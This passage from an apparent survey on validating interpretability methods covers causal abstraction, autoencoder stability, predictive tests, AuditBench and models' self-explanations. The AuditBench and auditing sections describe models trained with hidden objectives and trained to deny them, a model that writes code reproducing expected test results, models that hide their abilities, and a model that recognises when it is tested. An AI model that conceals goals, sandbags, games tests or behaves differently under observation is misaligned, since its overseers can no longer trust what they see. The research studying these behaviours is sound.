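Causal abstraction depends on a translation between activations and the algorithm's variables, such as the 20-degree rotation that rescued the explanation of the tiny "true or false" network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be as complicated as the researcher likes, and proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

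1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. Some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.
4. The steps of the algorithm can be fitted to the order of the network's layers.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof covers interchange interventions. Informally, it works because each layer still contains the whole input and can still lead to any output. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore use the network as little more than storage. It can read off the input, work out what the algorithm would do after the swap, and write in activations that produce that output.

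Their experiments suggest that the fifth assumption matters less than it seems. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name, which only the two larger models learned to do. But with a flexible translation, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. With linear translations, which include rotations, accuracy came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

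The theorem shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments partly address this, because Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to fit the translation. But on a different task, one of their three candidate algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy under every translation they tried, apparently because even the most flexible translation wasn't powerful enough.

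Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't store some concepts that way. Researchers can at least report the accuracy that the same kind of translation achieves on a network with random weights. If that accuracy is also near 100%, the result provides almost no information about the trained model.

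### Stable features from an unfaithful stand-in

Sparse autoencoders raise another problem, because their features belong to a separate network that only approximates the language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) imagine an autoencoder that activates the same few harmless features for every input. Its features would have a Jaccard index of 1 under every rewording of an input, and a safety auditor who relied on them would approve everything.

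Researchers studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate the output of one part of a layer, in five models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. They searched for the single synonym replacement that most changed the features, then compared the 20 most active features before and after. The average overlap across layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and on whether they used a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54.

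The paper proves that a certain algorithm gives reliable bounds on the gap between a layer and its stand-in. Despite its title, it doesn't prove that interpretability is impossible or that explanations are never unique. The algorithm takes a box of activations, in which each number may vary by up to a fixed amount from its original value. If it returns a bound δ, no number in the stand-in's output differs from the corresponding number in the model by more than δ anywhere in the box. The bound is conservative, so the true gap may be smaller.

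The guarantee covers one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff built the boxes from activations they had sampled at each layer, and did not trace every possible rewording through the network. A guarantee about the whole of GPT-2 would need larger boxes, about five times as large in the layer they report. Ladner and Althoff found substantial gaps, especially in later layers. Retraining an autoencoder to keep the gap small reduced the certified bound by about 90%.

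The retrained autoencoder's features were still unstable, and the algorithm could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 that they would stay there. Ladner and Althoff suspect that the model is partly responsible. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings. If the model processes the original and reworded sentences differently, a faithful explanation should change too. It therefore makes sense to compare how much the explanation changes with how much the model's processing changes.

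Even a very small gap wouldn't make the list of features unique. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Ladner and Althoff, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features.

### Whether better methods, realism or simplicity can settle it

Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems one at a time, and for estimation error they are largely right. The retrained autoencoder shows that stand-ins can improve too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many fixes so far, including random baselines and limits on how powerful a classifier may be, are statistical remedies that researchers adopted case by case. But even a perfect search for circuits in the two-pathway network would return three. Solving that problem requires better experiments, and nobody yet has a general method for choosing them for large models.

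A second, realist reply is that a trained network performs one definite computation, so there must be a fact about which algorithm it implements, whether or not current evidence reveals it. This seems right for the two-pathway network, where the fact is that both pathways work. But it doesn't help a researcher who has tested only the inputs, because a realist, even more than a pragmatist, needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

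Realists can fairly add that having several explanations is sometimes harmless. A calculation can have one correct description in terms of digits and another in terms of individual neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations can be meaningfully compared only at a fixed level of detail, and that one circuit will therefore have several interpretations at different levels. Differences in level do not account for the 45,543 readings of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the type of explanation before counting.

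The third reply is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. This works best against underspecification, where preferring linear translations, for example, excludes most of the spurious matches in random networks. It works badly against overdetermination because {A} and {B} are equally simple and play identical roles, so simplicity can't decide between them. Choosing the simplest explanation also rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that was right in every row of the table. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

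How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants a smaller network can keep either pathway and delete the other. But if a developer tries to remove a harmful behaviour by deleting pathway A, because every search returned it as the circuit, the behaviour will continue through pathway B.

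## Testing explanations by prediction and experiment

An engineer who deletes pathway A soon learns whether the explanation behind that decision was complete, because the behaviour either stops or continues. Researchers can run such tests deliberately through predictive validation, in which they use an explanation to forecast behaviour it wasn't built from and check whether the forecast comes true. The term covers at least four tests of very different difficulty.

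One claim about GPT-2 small is that certain heads copy the name that has appeared only once. A researcher could test this claim by using it to predict the model's answers on new sentences from the same templates, or on an unfamiliar kind of text, such as sentences full of typing errors. The researcher could also test the method behind the claim by running it on a network in which someone else has built a known mechanism. The claim might also suggest an experiment with an unknown result, such as removing the heads to see whether the model's summaries of two-person conversations get worse too. An explanation that passes one of these tests may fail another.

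### Forecasting familiar cases

Testing an explanation on held-out cases of a familiar kind is easiest, but it can support only very limited conclusions. Joshi and colleagues accept that when a language model's description of a feature correctly predicts where the feature will be active in new text, the description separates active contexts from inactive ones. They point out that this doesn't confirm that the feature affects the model's output.

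*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out cases to test a method that explains a model's output by the words in the prompt, without looking inside the model. In one example, a model rates "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Methods that score each word separately do not show that "never" and "fails" matter as a pair.

SPEX hides, or masks, different sets of words and records the model's score each time. In an invented example, the score is 3 with both words visible, −3 with only "fails", −1 with only "never" and 1 with neither. Let s be +1 for a visible word and −1 for a masked one. All four scores then fit

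score = 1 × s(never) + 0 × s(fails) + 2 × s(never) × s(fails)

The last term is the interaction between the words. This is a small Fourier expansion, and the general form has one term for every possible set of words S:

f(s) = Σ c(S) × (the product of s over the words in S)

A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, so SPEX relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. It picks its masks using an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. Each important set of words produces its own pattern of rises and falls across the masks, and a decoder uses the pattern to identify the words in the set. With the settings Kang and colleagues chose, a 1,000-word text takes about 38,000 runs of the model, even though its words form about 166 million groups of three.

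To test the result, they used the few terms SPEX had found to forecast the model's score under 10,000 random masks for each text. They measured success by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared variation of the scores)

A value of 1 means perfect predictions. In the invented example, the formula scores 1 with the interaction and 0.2 without it. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score words separately.

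This test covers only masked versions of one text. A random mask hides about half the words, so most of the test cases are garbled sentences that nobody would type. SPEX also produces a new explanation for each text, so a high R² for one explanation doesn't show that the next will be accurate.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on GPT-4o mini, a closed model from OpenAI. When they changed the well-known trolley puzzle so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX traced part of the error to a combination of the words "trolley" (twice), "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the original puzzle. If so, replacing those words with less familiar ones should reduce the errors. That would be a more informative test than another 10,000 random masks, because the result could clearly contradict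 the explanation.

### Forecasting unfamiliar cases

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict when it will make mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. The study used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

One of these was the names task. Interchange interventions had identified a location where the network stores whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers used a method they call counterfactual simulation. For each new prompt, they copied the value at that location into runs on several sentences the model was known to handle correctly. If the value means "first", each of those runs should output its own first name. When this happened reliably, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

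They compared it with two other forecasting methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The other trains a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The price task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits.

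| Forecast based on | Prices, familiar prompts | Prices, different currency format | Names, familiar prompts | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Classifier on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The classifier did best on familiar price prompts and worst when the currency format changed. A researcher who tested only on familiar prompts would have chosen the wrong method. Across all five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of 10 unfamiliar settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

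This is some of the best evidence that interventions reveal something useful beyond the prompts researchers test them on. But the method forecasts only whether an answer will be right, not what a wrong answer will be. Huang and colleagues report that it had no advantage over confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, probably because researchers know so little about any mechanism those subjects share. They also found that some locations in early layers were poor at forecasting mistakes, even though interventions there had strong effects. The model may compute the values at these locations correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

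The unfamiliar prompts were also only moderately unfamiliar, because Huang and colleagues changed the wording, language or spelling but kept the task the same. People who write jailbreaks have no reason to limit themselves to such changes.

### Recovering a known answer

When researchers already know a network's mechanism, they can compare an explanation with it directly. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests its method, CD-T, against circuits that people had found by hand.

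CD-T splits an activation into a relevant part, which comes from the component under study, and an irrelevant part, which comes from everything else. It carries both parts forward through the network. For example, if the parts are 2 and 6 and the next layer halves its input and adds 1, halving gives 1 and 3. CD-T divides the added 1 in the same proportion, so the parts become 1.25 and 3.75. Their sum, 5, is the layer's output for an input of 8.

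Attention needs another rule because it multiplies numbers that each have a relevant and an irrelevant part. If one number is 2 + 6 and the other is 1 + 3, with the relevant part first, their product is 32. CD-T counts only 2 × 1 = 2 as relevant and the remaining 30 as irrelevant. This is a convention, since 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 each depend on both a relevant and an irrelevant part.

CD-T finds a circuit by treating the difference between a head's output and its average output as the relevant part. It identifies the heads whose relevant parts contribute most to the model's answer, then the earlier heads that contribute most to those, and drops any that don't help. The search stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving. It takes seconds, while ACDC often takes hours.

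Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T on the names task, the years task and code documentation completion. On the scale used in the table above, CD-T averaged 97% at ranking heads in the hand-made circuits above other heads. Its circuits matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP's circuits did. They were also more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits, even when those random circuits contained up to about 60% of the model.

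However, nobody planted these circuits, so they may not be the right answers. Hand-made circuits for the same tasks did badly in Shi and colleagues' tests, and Hsu and colleagues call them an imperfect standard. The 97% figure shows that CD-T quickly finds much the same heads as careful people did, which is useful, but not that those people were right.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a behaviour into a model and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The same people can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, and one model is too few to compare methods.

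AuditBench therefore replaces the human teams with an AI agent and uses 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or opposing the regulation of AI. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour.

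The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It uses a helper model to write many varied openings of texts, which the target model continues. Tools that examine or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

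Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but a lot in some cases. With one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only prompt the model. In another case, the autoencoder correctly identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent never worked out that the model was writing solutions that merely reproduced the expected test results. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap between the evidence a tool provides and the agent's use of it to narrow as agents improve.

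These experiments measure whether an investigator discovers what a model does, not how it does it. An agent can notice a model's flattery in an ordinary chat without learning anything about its attention heads. The comparison with chat is valuable because it shows how much examining the model's internals adds. So far, this has often been less than interpretability researchers hoped.

A success rate also leaves out false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless models with models that hid their abilities. The auditors at first classified only one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With more tools, they classified two of five correctly. AuditBench contains no harmless models, and its ten guesses per run make it easy to be right once while being wrong nine times. A developer deciding whether to release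 a model would need to know how often an audit misses a problem and how often it raises a false alarm.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that develops gradually throughout training might be spread more widely.

### Experiments that could fail

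In the remaining test, an explanation leads to a new experiment whose result nobody knows beforehand. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a method around this idea in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*. The method explains parts of the human brain rather than a language model, but it uses language models at almost every step.

Three volunteers listened to 20 hours of stories in a brain scanner. The researchers passed the text through language models and used the resulting activations to predict the signal from each voxel. They built several predictors with different language models to make sure the predictions didn't depend on a single model, and kept only voxels whose predicted signals correlated with new recordings at above 0.15.

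They then looked for the phrases of up to three words that produced the highest predicted signal in a voxel, and asked a language model to summarize what those phrases had in common, for example "food preparation". This explanation describes the predictor, which could be wrong about the brain. So a language model wrote a new story in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's explanation, and the volunteers returned to the scanner to read it.

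Antonello and colleagues tested 17 voxels in each of three volunteers. In 41 of the 51 voxels, the signal was higher during the voxel's own paragraph than during the others. Explanations with no predictive value would have succeeded for about 25 or 26. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. The explanations therefore capture part of what these voxels respond to, though Antonello and colleagues note that something else may also drive the voxels' responses.

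A harder experiment concerned three brain areas that all respond to descriptions of places. For each area, the researchers looked for an explanation that would activate it but not the other two. Location names worked for one area and, surprisingly, unappetizing foods worked for another. The explanation for the third area, spatial positions and directions, activated all three. This failure makes the successes more convincing because it shows that the experiment could reject an explanation.

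### How TRUST grades these methods

TRUST, Sanchez and Yu's scheme for grading interpretation methods, combines several of these tests. Each of its five tiers is meant to require stronger independent evidence than the last. Sanchez and Yu apply it to iterative random forests (iRF), CD-T, SPEX and generative causal testing (GCT).

| Tier | What it demands | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
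| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, and the interpretation reflects its internal logic and is useful to particular people | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Epistemic grounding | Independent experts can review the output efficiently, preferably blinded and with false examples mixed in | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Semantic understanding | Similar inputs give similar interpretations, and different users understand them the same way | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
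| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Prospective validation | The output leads to new experiments or actions, and the results confirm it | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

The grades apply to particular uses. For CD-T, Sanchez and Yu consider a version of BERT that reads pathology reports and assigns a score for prostate cancer. Urologists found the highlighted words relevant to the diagnosis, and the highlights helped them tell better models from worse ones. But a circuit of attention heads describes a flow of computation, and there is no clear evidence that doctors can translate it into medical reasons, which lowers CD-T's grades on the first three tiers.

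SPEX has a similar problem. Sanchez and Yu consider its use on questions that require facts from several documents, where human annotators had marked the relevant facts but not how they interact. SPEX identifies interactions between words or sentences, so agreement with the annotators checks only part of its output. GCT loses marks because the language model that summarizes the phrases may oversimplify or invent something. It gets its top grade for the return visits to the scanner.

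Sanchez and Yu say that the development of iRF inspired the principles behind TRUST. Its top grades are therefore unsurprising, and they aren't independent evidence that either the method or the scheme is good. A fairer test would apply the scheme to methods its inventors had never seen.

Yu is also a co-author of all four methods. The grades aren't simply flattering, because CD-T and SPEX receive no "robust" grades. But Sanchez and Yu describe the assessments of the three newer methods as brief demonstrations, and they give no rule for where "partial" ends and "robust" begins. They write that SPEX falls short on the fourth tier but grade it "partial" in their table, so the verdict there is unclear. Joshi and colleagues measured how far independent raters agreed on their ratings of claims, but nobody has done this for TRUST's grades, so the stability of those grades is unknown.

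The top grade for iRF on the fifth tier rests partly on the fruit fly study, where the confirming experiments were already in the literature, so the check was good but not prospective. The heart study involved new experiments, but its 4 successes out of 5 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Sanchez and Yu say that GCT's success rates were overall lower than iRF's. GCT's 41 successes out of 51 are about 80%, the same rate as in the heart study, although a rise of any size counted as a success for GCT.

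For readers interested in frontier models, the largest omission is that TRUST does not grade a circuit study of a frontier model. Doing so would be hard because the second tier relies on independent experts who already know the subject, as cardiologists know about hearts, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a frontier model's internals. Models with planted behaviours could partly fill the experts' role, and the fourth tier already includes tests in settings where the right answer is known.

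### Success on a task as the test

Neel Nanda's team would put much more weight on practical results. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains why it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a talk dated 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make a researcher more confident of progress towards the goal.

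The team's best argument for testing explanations by prediction is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving them and judged progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from few features. The scores improved, but nobody could tell from a score how useful the method was. The team learned more by testing the prediction that, if the features were meaningful, classifiers built on them would handle unfamiliar data better. The classifiers mostly didn't, and the team then reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, though it still considers them good at finding things nobody thought to look for.

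It also points to an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers did not need a full account of how the model recognizes tests.

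Explanation can still play a large part in this view. Google DeepMind's proxy tasks include finding a planted goal and making any falsifiable prediction, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. Barez and colleagues, who list pragmatic interpretability among six orientations in the field, also use the search for a planted goal as their example. The disagreement with Yu's approach is mostly about what must come before the test. Nanda's team would accept a method that works on a well-chosen task even if nobody knows why it works.

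Joshi and colleagues require a proxy task to rule out other internal explanations that would also solve it but fail on the real problem, because success on a test task may not carry over. That makes the choice of proxy a question of identifiability, as the choice of experiment was in the network with two pathways. Google DeepMind concedes much of this and gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every lie that a model planned more carefully.

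The AuditBench results show that this happens in practice. Someone who had tested the tools that examine activations on only the easiest models would have concluded that they help, which is wrong for the harder ones. The 8% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also needs careful interpretation. Google DeepMind says that a core difficulty in such work is checking that a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness of being tested rather than from a side effect of the intervention. In AuditBench, a pattern meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to misbehaviour they didn't have. Although that was a different pattern in a different model, it shows that researchers could mistake a side effect for a discovery.

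### Whether prediction can replace stability

If an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on every kind of prompt its users care about, those who want only the predictions have little reason to ask whether another search would find the same attention heads. For them, good prediction can replace a stable list of components, and Nanda's team is right that demanding more would waste effort.

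Accurate predictions don't establish which features or components are responsible for a result, as Yu's brain study and the network with two pathways both showed. Anyone who plans to delete a component, or tells a regulator that it causes a behaviour, is relying on the list of responsible components being correct. In those cases, the list should hold up under different prompts and search methods, and under a direct test for alternatives.

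Forecasting also relies on stability. In Huang and colleagues' study, the most successful forecasts of unfamiliar behaviour came from counterfactual simulation, which is a kind of stability test. It takes a value from one prompt, inserts it into many others and checks whether its effect stays the same. Huang and colleagues describe this as measuring how robust a causal relation is to changes in the background.

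Stability checks can also reduce the number of expensive experiments needed. Antonello and colleagues searched for small specialized regions at the front of the brain, starting with 582 candidates in one volunteer and 535 in another. They discarded every candidate whose explanation scored below 0.6 for stability, which left 73 and 128, and designed their new scans around those. In the scans, 47 regions in one volunteer and 21 in the other responded significantly to their stories. They also report that explanations were more accurate where the underlying predictors were stable and predicted well. Because they didn't test the discarded explanations in the new scans, nobody knows how many would have worked.

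A forecast's success must also be stable across tests. If a developer claims that switching off a feature reduces deception, even a large reduction on one set of prompts is weak evidence. The developer should repeat the test on different kinds of prompts and on models with different planted behaviours, including some harmless ones, and report the failures.

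## The case for rethinking interpretability around language models

A doctor or bank manager who wants to know why a model made a decision would probably rather ask it than study its attention heads. In their 2024 position paper, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that language models make this possible, so interpretability should widen its aims. They cite interviews in which physicians and policymakers strongly preferred interactive explanations, particularly dialogues in ordinary language.

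### The argument for wider aims

The argument begins with how little older methods could express. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an input, such as words or pixels, that most affected a model's output. Suppose a model recommends intensive care and the map highlights a patient's age and the word "breathless". The doctor can see that both mattered, but not whether the model treats age as a risk in itself or only in patients who are short of breath. A written explanation could state which. Singh and colleagues add that language can help people understand data they can't easily read, such as DNA sequences.

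Users can also ask follow-up questions, such as why the model rejected another answer or how it would treat a similar case. This splits a long explanation into several calls to the model, and people can check each one separately.

Language models can explain whole datasets as well as single outputs. In dataset explanation, the language model is a tool for understanding the data. In one approach, an analyst fits a generalized additive model, which predicts an outcome by adding up one curve for each feature. A language model then receives each curve as a series of numbers and describes anything surprising in it. The language model may rely heavily on what it learned about the subject in training and describe what is usually true instead of what this dataset shows.

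These premises concern what language models can express, not whether it is true. Singh and colleagues put hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanations, first among the challenges, and say that unreliability limits every explanation a language model gives. They warn that a small change to a prompt can completely change the substance of the output. They also cite work in which explanations seemed correct but contradicted the model's own answers to related questions. Their paper still ends by suggesting, more as a hope than a finding, that language models may soon offer "the holy grail of interpretability".

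### What the paper keeps from the Berkeley tradition

The 2024 paper adapts a definition of interpretable machine learning that Singh co-wrote with Yu and three others in 2019. It defines interpretation as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that are in the data or that the model has learned. Knowledge is relevant if it is useful for a particular problem and audience. For example, a programmer may need an explanation that helps fit generated code into a larger program, whereas a doctor may need to know whether to trust a diagnosis.

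The paper's ideal test is whether an explanation helps people get better results in a real setting. Asking whether they like the explanation isn't enough, because people may like one that doesn't improve their results. This ideal test resembles the top tier of TRUST and the approach of Nanda's team. Singh and colleagues also accept tests that take less effort, such as whether a description of one part of a network lets someone predict that part's behaviour.

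They set no general stability requirement, though they mention altering a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes, and they recommend research on making models more consistent. An explanation could pass their ideal test and still be unstable. For example, a tool might improve doctors' decisions on average while giving different reasons for the same patient on different days. That may not matter if a doctor uses the tool only as a prompt to think again, but it would matter if the doctor copies the reason into the patient's record.

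### Checking a description of a dataset

One of the methods they recommend against hallucination is iPrompt, which Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, built to find a short description of the pattern in a dataset. In their main example, each item has two numbers and an answer, such as 2 and 5 with 7, or 3 and 1 with 4. The method works as follows:

1. Show a language model some of the data and have it complete a sentence about how to get the output from the input. It might suggest "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output".
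2. Put each suggestion in front of the data as an instruction, and measure how much probability the model then gives to the right answers.
3. Keep the best suggestions, here "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order".
4. Cut these off at a random point, leaving "Combine the" and "Sum", and have the model finish them in new ways, such as "Sum the numbers".
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops improving.

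The method looks for the readable description s with the highest total

score(s) = Σ log P(right answer yᵢ, given description s and input xᵢ)

In a hypothetical example, the model gives the two right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 after "Sum the numbers", but 0.2 and 0.1 after "Return the output". The log probabilities sum to about −0.33 and −3.91, so the first description scores higher. This is a form of predictive validation, because a description has to help the model get the answers right to score well.

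With GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the top description was correct for 60% of the arithmetic tasks and for 37% and 28% of the tasks in two language collections. Without the search, the model's suggestions were correct for 3%, 1% and 1%. These figures are slightly too high, because a description counted as correct if it contained a keyword such as "add" or "sum". GPT-J couldn't do many of the tasks even with the right instruction, and Singh, Morris and colleagues found that the search worked well only on tasks the model could do. The results date from 2022 and current models find such tasks easy, but the same limit applies to any dataset whose pattern a model can't use.

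The score also depends on wording. When the researchers gave the arithmetic descriptions to another model of about the same size, it answered 19.3% of questions correctly with iPrompt's descriptions and 12.7% with the correct ones written by people. A correct description can score lower than a less accurate one that suits the model better. Testing the top-scoring description on several models reduces this risk. The correct descriptions did better on the two larger models the researchers tried.

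### How well models explain themselves

A language model that explains its own decision raises a harder problem, because nobody has a list of right answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success is

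gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanation helped by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have access to some information about themselves that other models lack, though the advantage is small.

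The finding that explanations help on average was stable when the researchers varied the prompts. Individual explanations can still be badly wrong. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

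*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested explanations more directly by changing the factors that models named. Eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families chose financial advisers for invented clients and rated the risk of prompts, naming the three factors that had influenced them most. A factor scored high on necessity if changing it often changed the decision. It scored high on sufficiency if the decision usually stayed the same when the researchers kept that factor and removed or masked the others.

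| Measure | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Responses that omitted a factor more necessary than one they named | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses that omitted a factor more sufficient than one they named | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Instability when models used their own words | 0.929 | 0.858 |
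| Instability when models chose from a fixed list | 0.235 | 0.240 |

The correlations are positive but modest. Chance alone would produce some omissions, because the researchers compared the strongest of each client's 15 unnamed factors with the weakest of the three named ones, using only three trials per factor. The prompts contained only three or four risks each, which left the models little to omit.

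The last two rows come from a preliminary comparison of how much the factors a model named changed when the researchers repeated the question. Models that used their own words were far less consistent. Some of this inconsistency may be harmless, since "net worth" and "total wealth" could count as different factors. Pawar and colleagues also point out that a model can name the same factors every time and still be wrong about what drives its decisions.

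The two studies are compatible because an explanation can mention enough of the truth to improve predictions and still leave out something important. Training may help. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) made models' explanations of themselves more faithful on three classification tasks, with some signs of improvement on tasks outside training. They built their training examples with feature attribution, an older kind of explanation that scores how much each part of the input matters.

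Models' reports about their own state seem easier to sway. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), four models at the frontier in late 2025 worked on an impossible task and rated their distress from 1 to 7 at each step. They could use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state", but it did nothing to the task. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it, and the tool's description accounted for most of the effect. A neutral tool had a smaller effect in every model. Szeider takes no position on whether the ratings reflect any real state. The experiment shows that the ratings are a poor guide to progress on a task, but it didn't test the reasons models give for their answers.

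### Whether dialogue helps the user

The paper's own test, whether people make better decisions, would be the strongest test of the case for dialogue. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) ran such a test in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people who judged loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their decisions. One group received no explanations. The others could explore explanations on a dashboard, through two kinds of scripted chat, or by talking freely to a language model.

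The AI's advice was right 70% of the time. No form of explanation significantly improved people's accuracy, and all of them made people more likely to give up a correct decision when the AI disagreed. On a score for keeping correct decisions in such cases, where 1 is best, people without explanations averaged 0.57, those with the dashboard 0.29 and those who talked to the language model 0.11. Each person saw only about three cases of wrong advice, so individual scores are rough, but the differences between these averages are large. People who talked to the language model also understood significantly less about which features the AI relied on than the other groups with explanations. He and colleagues think fluent answers gave them an illusion of understanding. According to the abstract, chat improved understanding, but the study's formal tests showed no significant benefit.

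A smaller experiment found neither harm nor benefit. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, had 42 people predict bicycle rentals using a deliberately flawed model. Half could question a chat assistant, and half could read a fixed list of questions and answers. Both groups predicted better than the model. The chat group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and the other group 47%, a difference well within chance. The results are preliminary, and many participants made little use of the help offered.

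Both studies used chat to explain small prediction models, so they provide little evidence on whether dialogue helps people understand a language model. They do weaken the general claim that people understand more when they can ask questions. Dialogue may still help people find information. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), five people with healthcare backgrounds saw different strengths in a chat assistant and a dashboard, and the three the researchers interviewed wanted both in one tool. As a sensible safeguard, the assistant's language model chose which explanation method to run but did not receive the results, which appeared in fixed templates. This prevented it from misreporting numbers, although it could still misunderstand questions.

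### Explanations by and for AI agents

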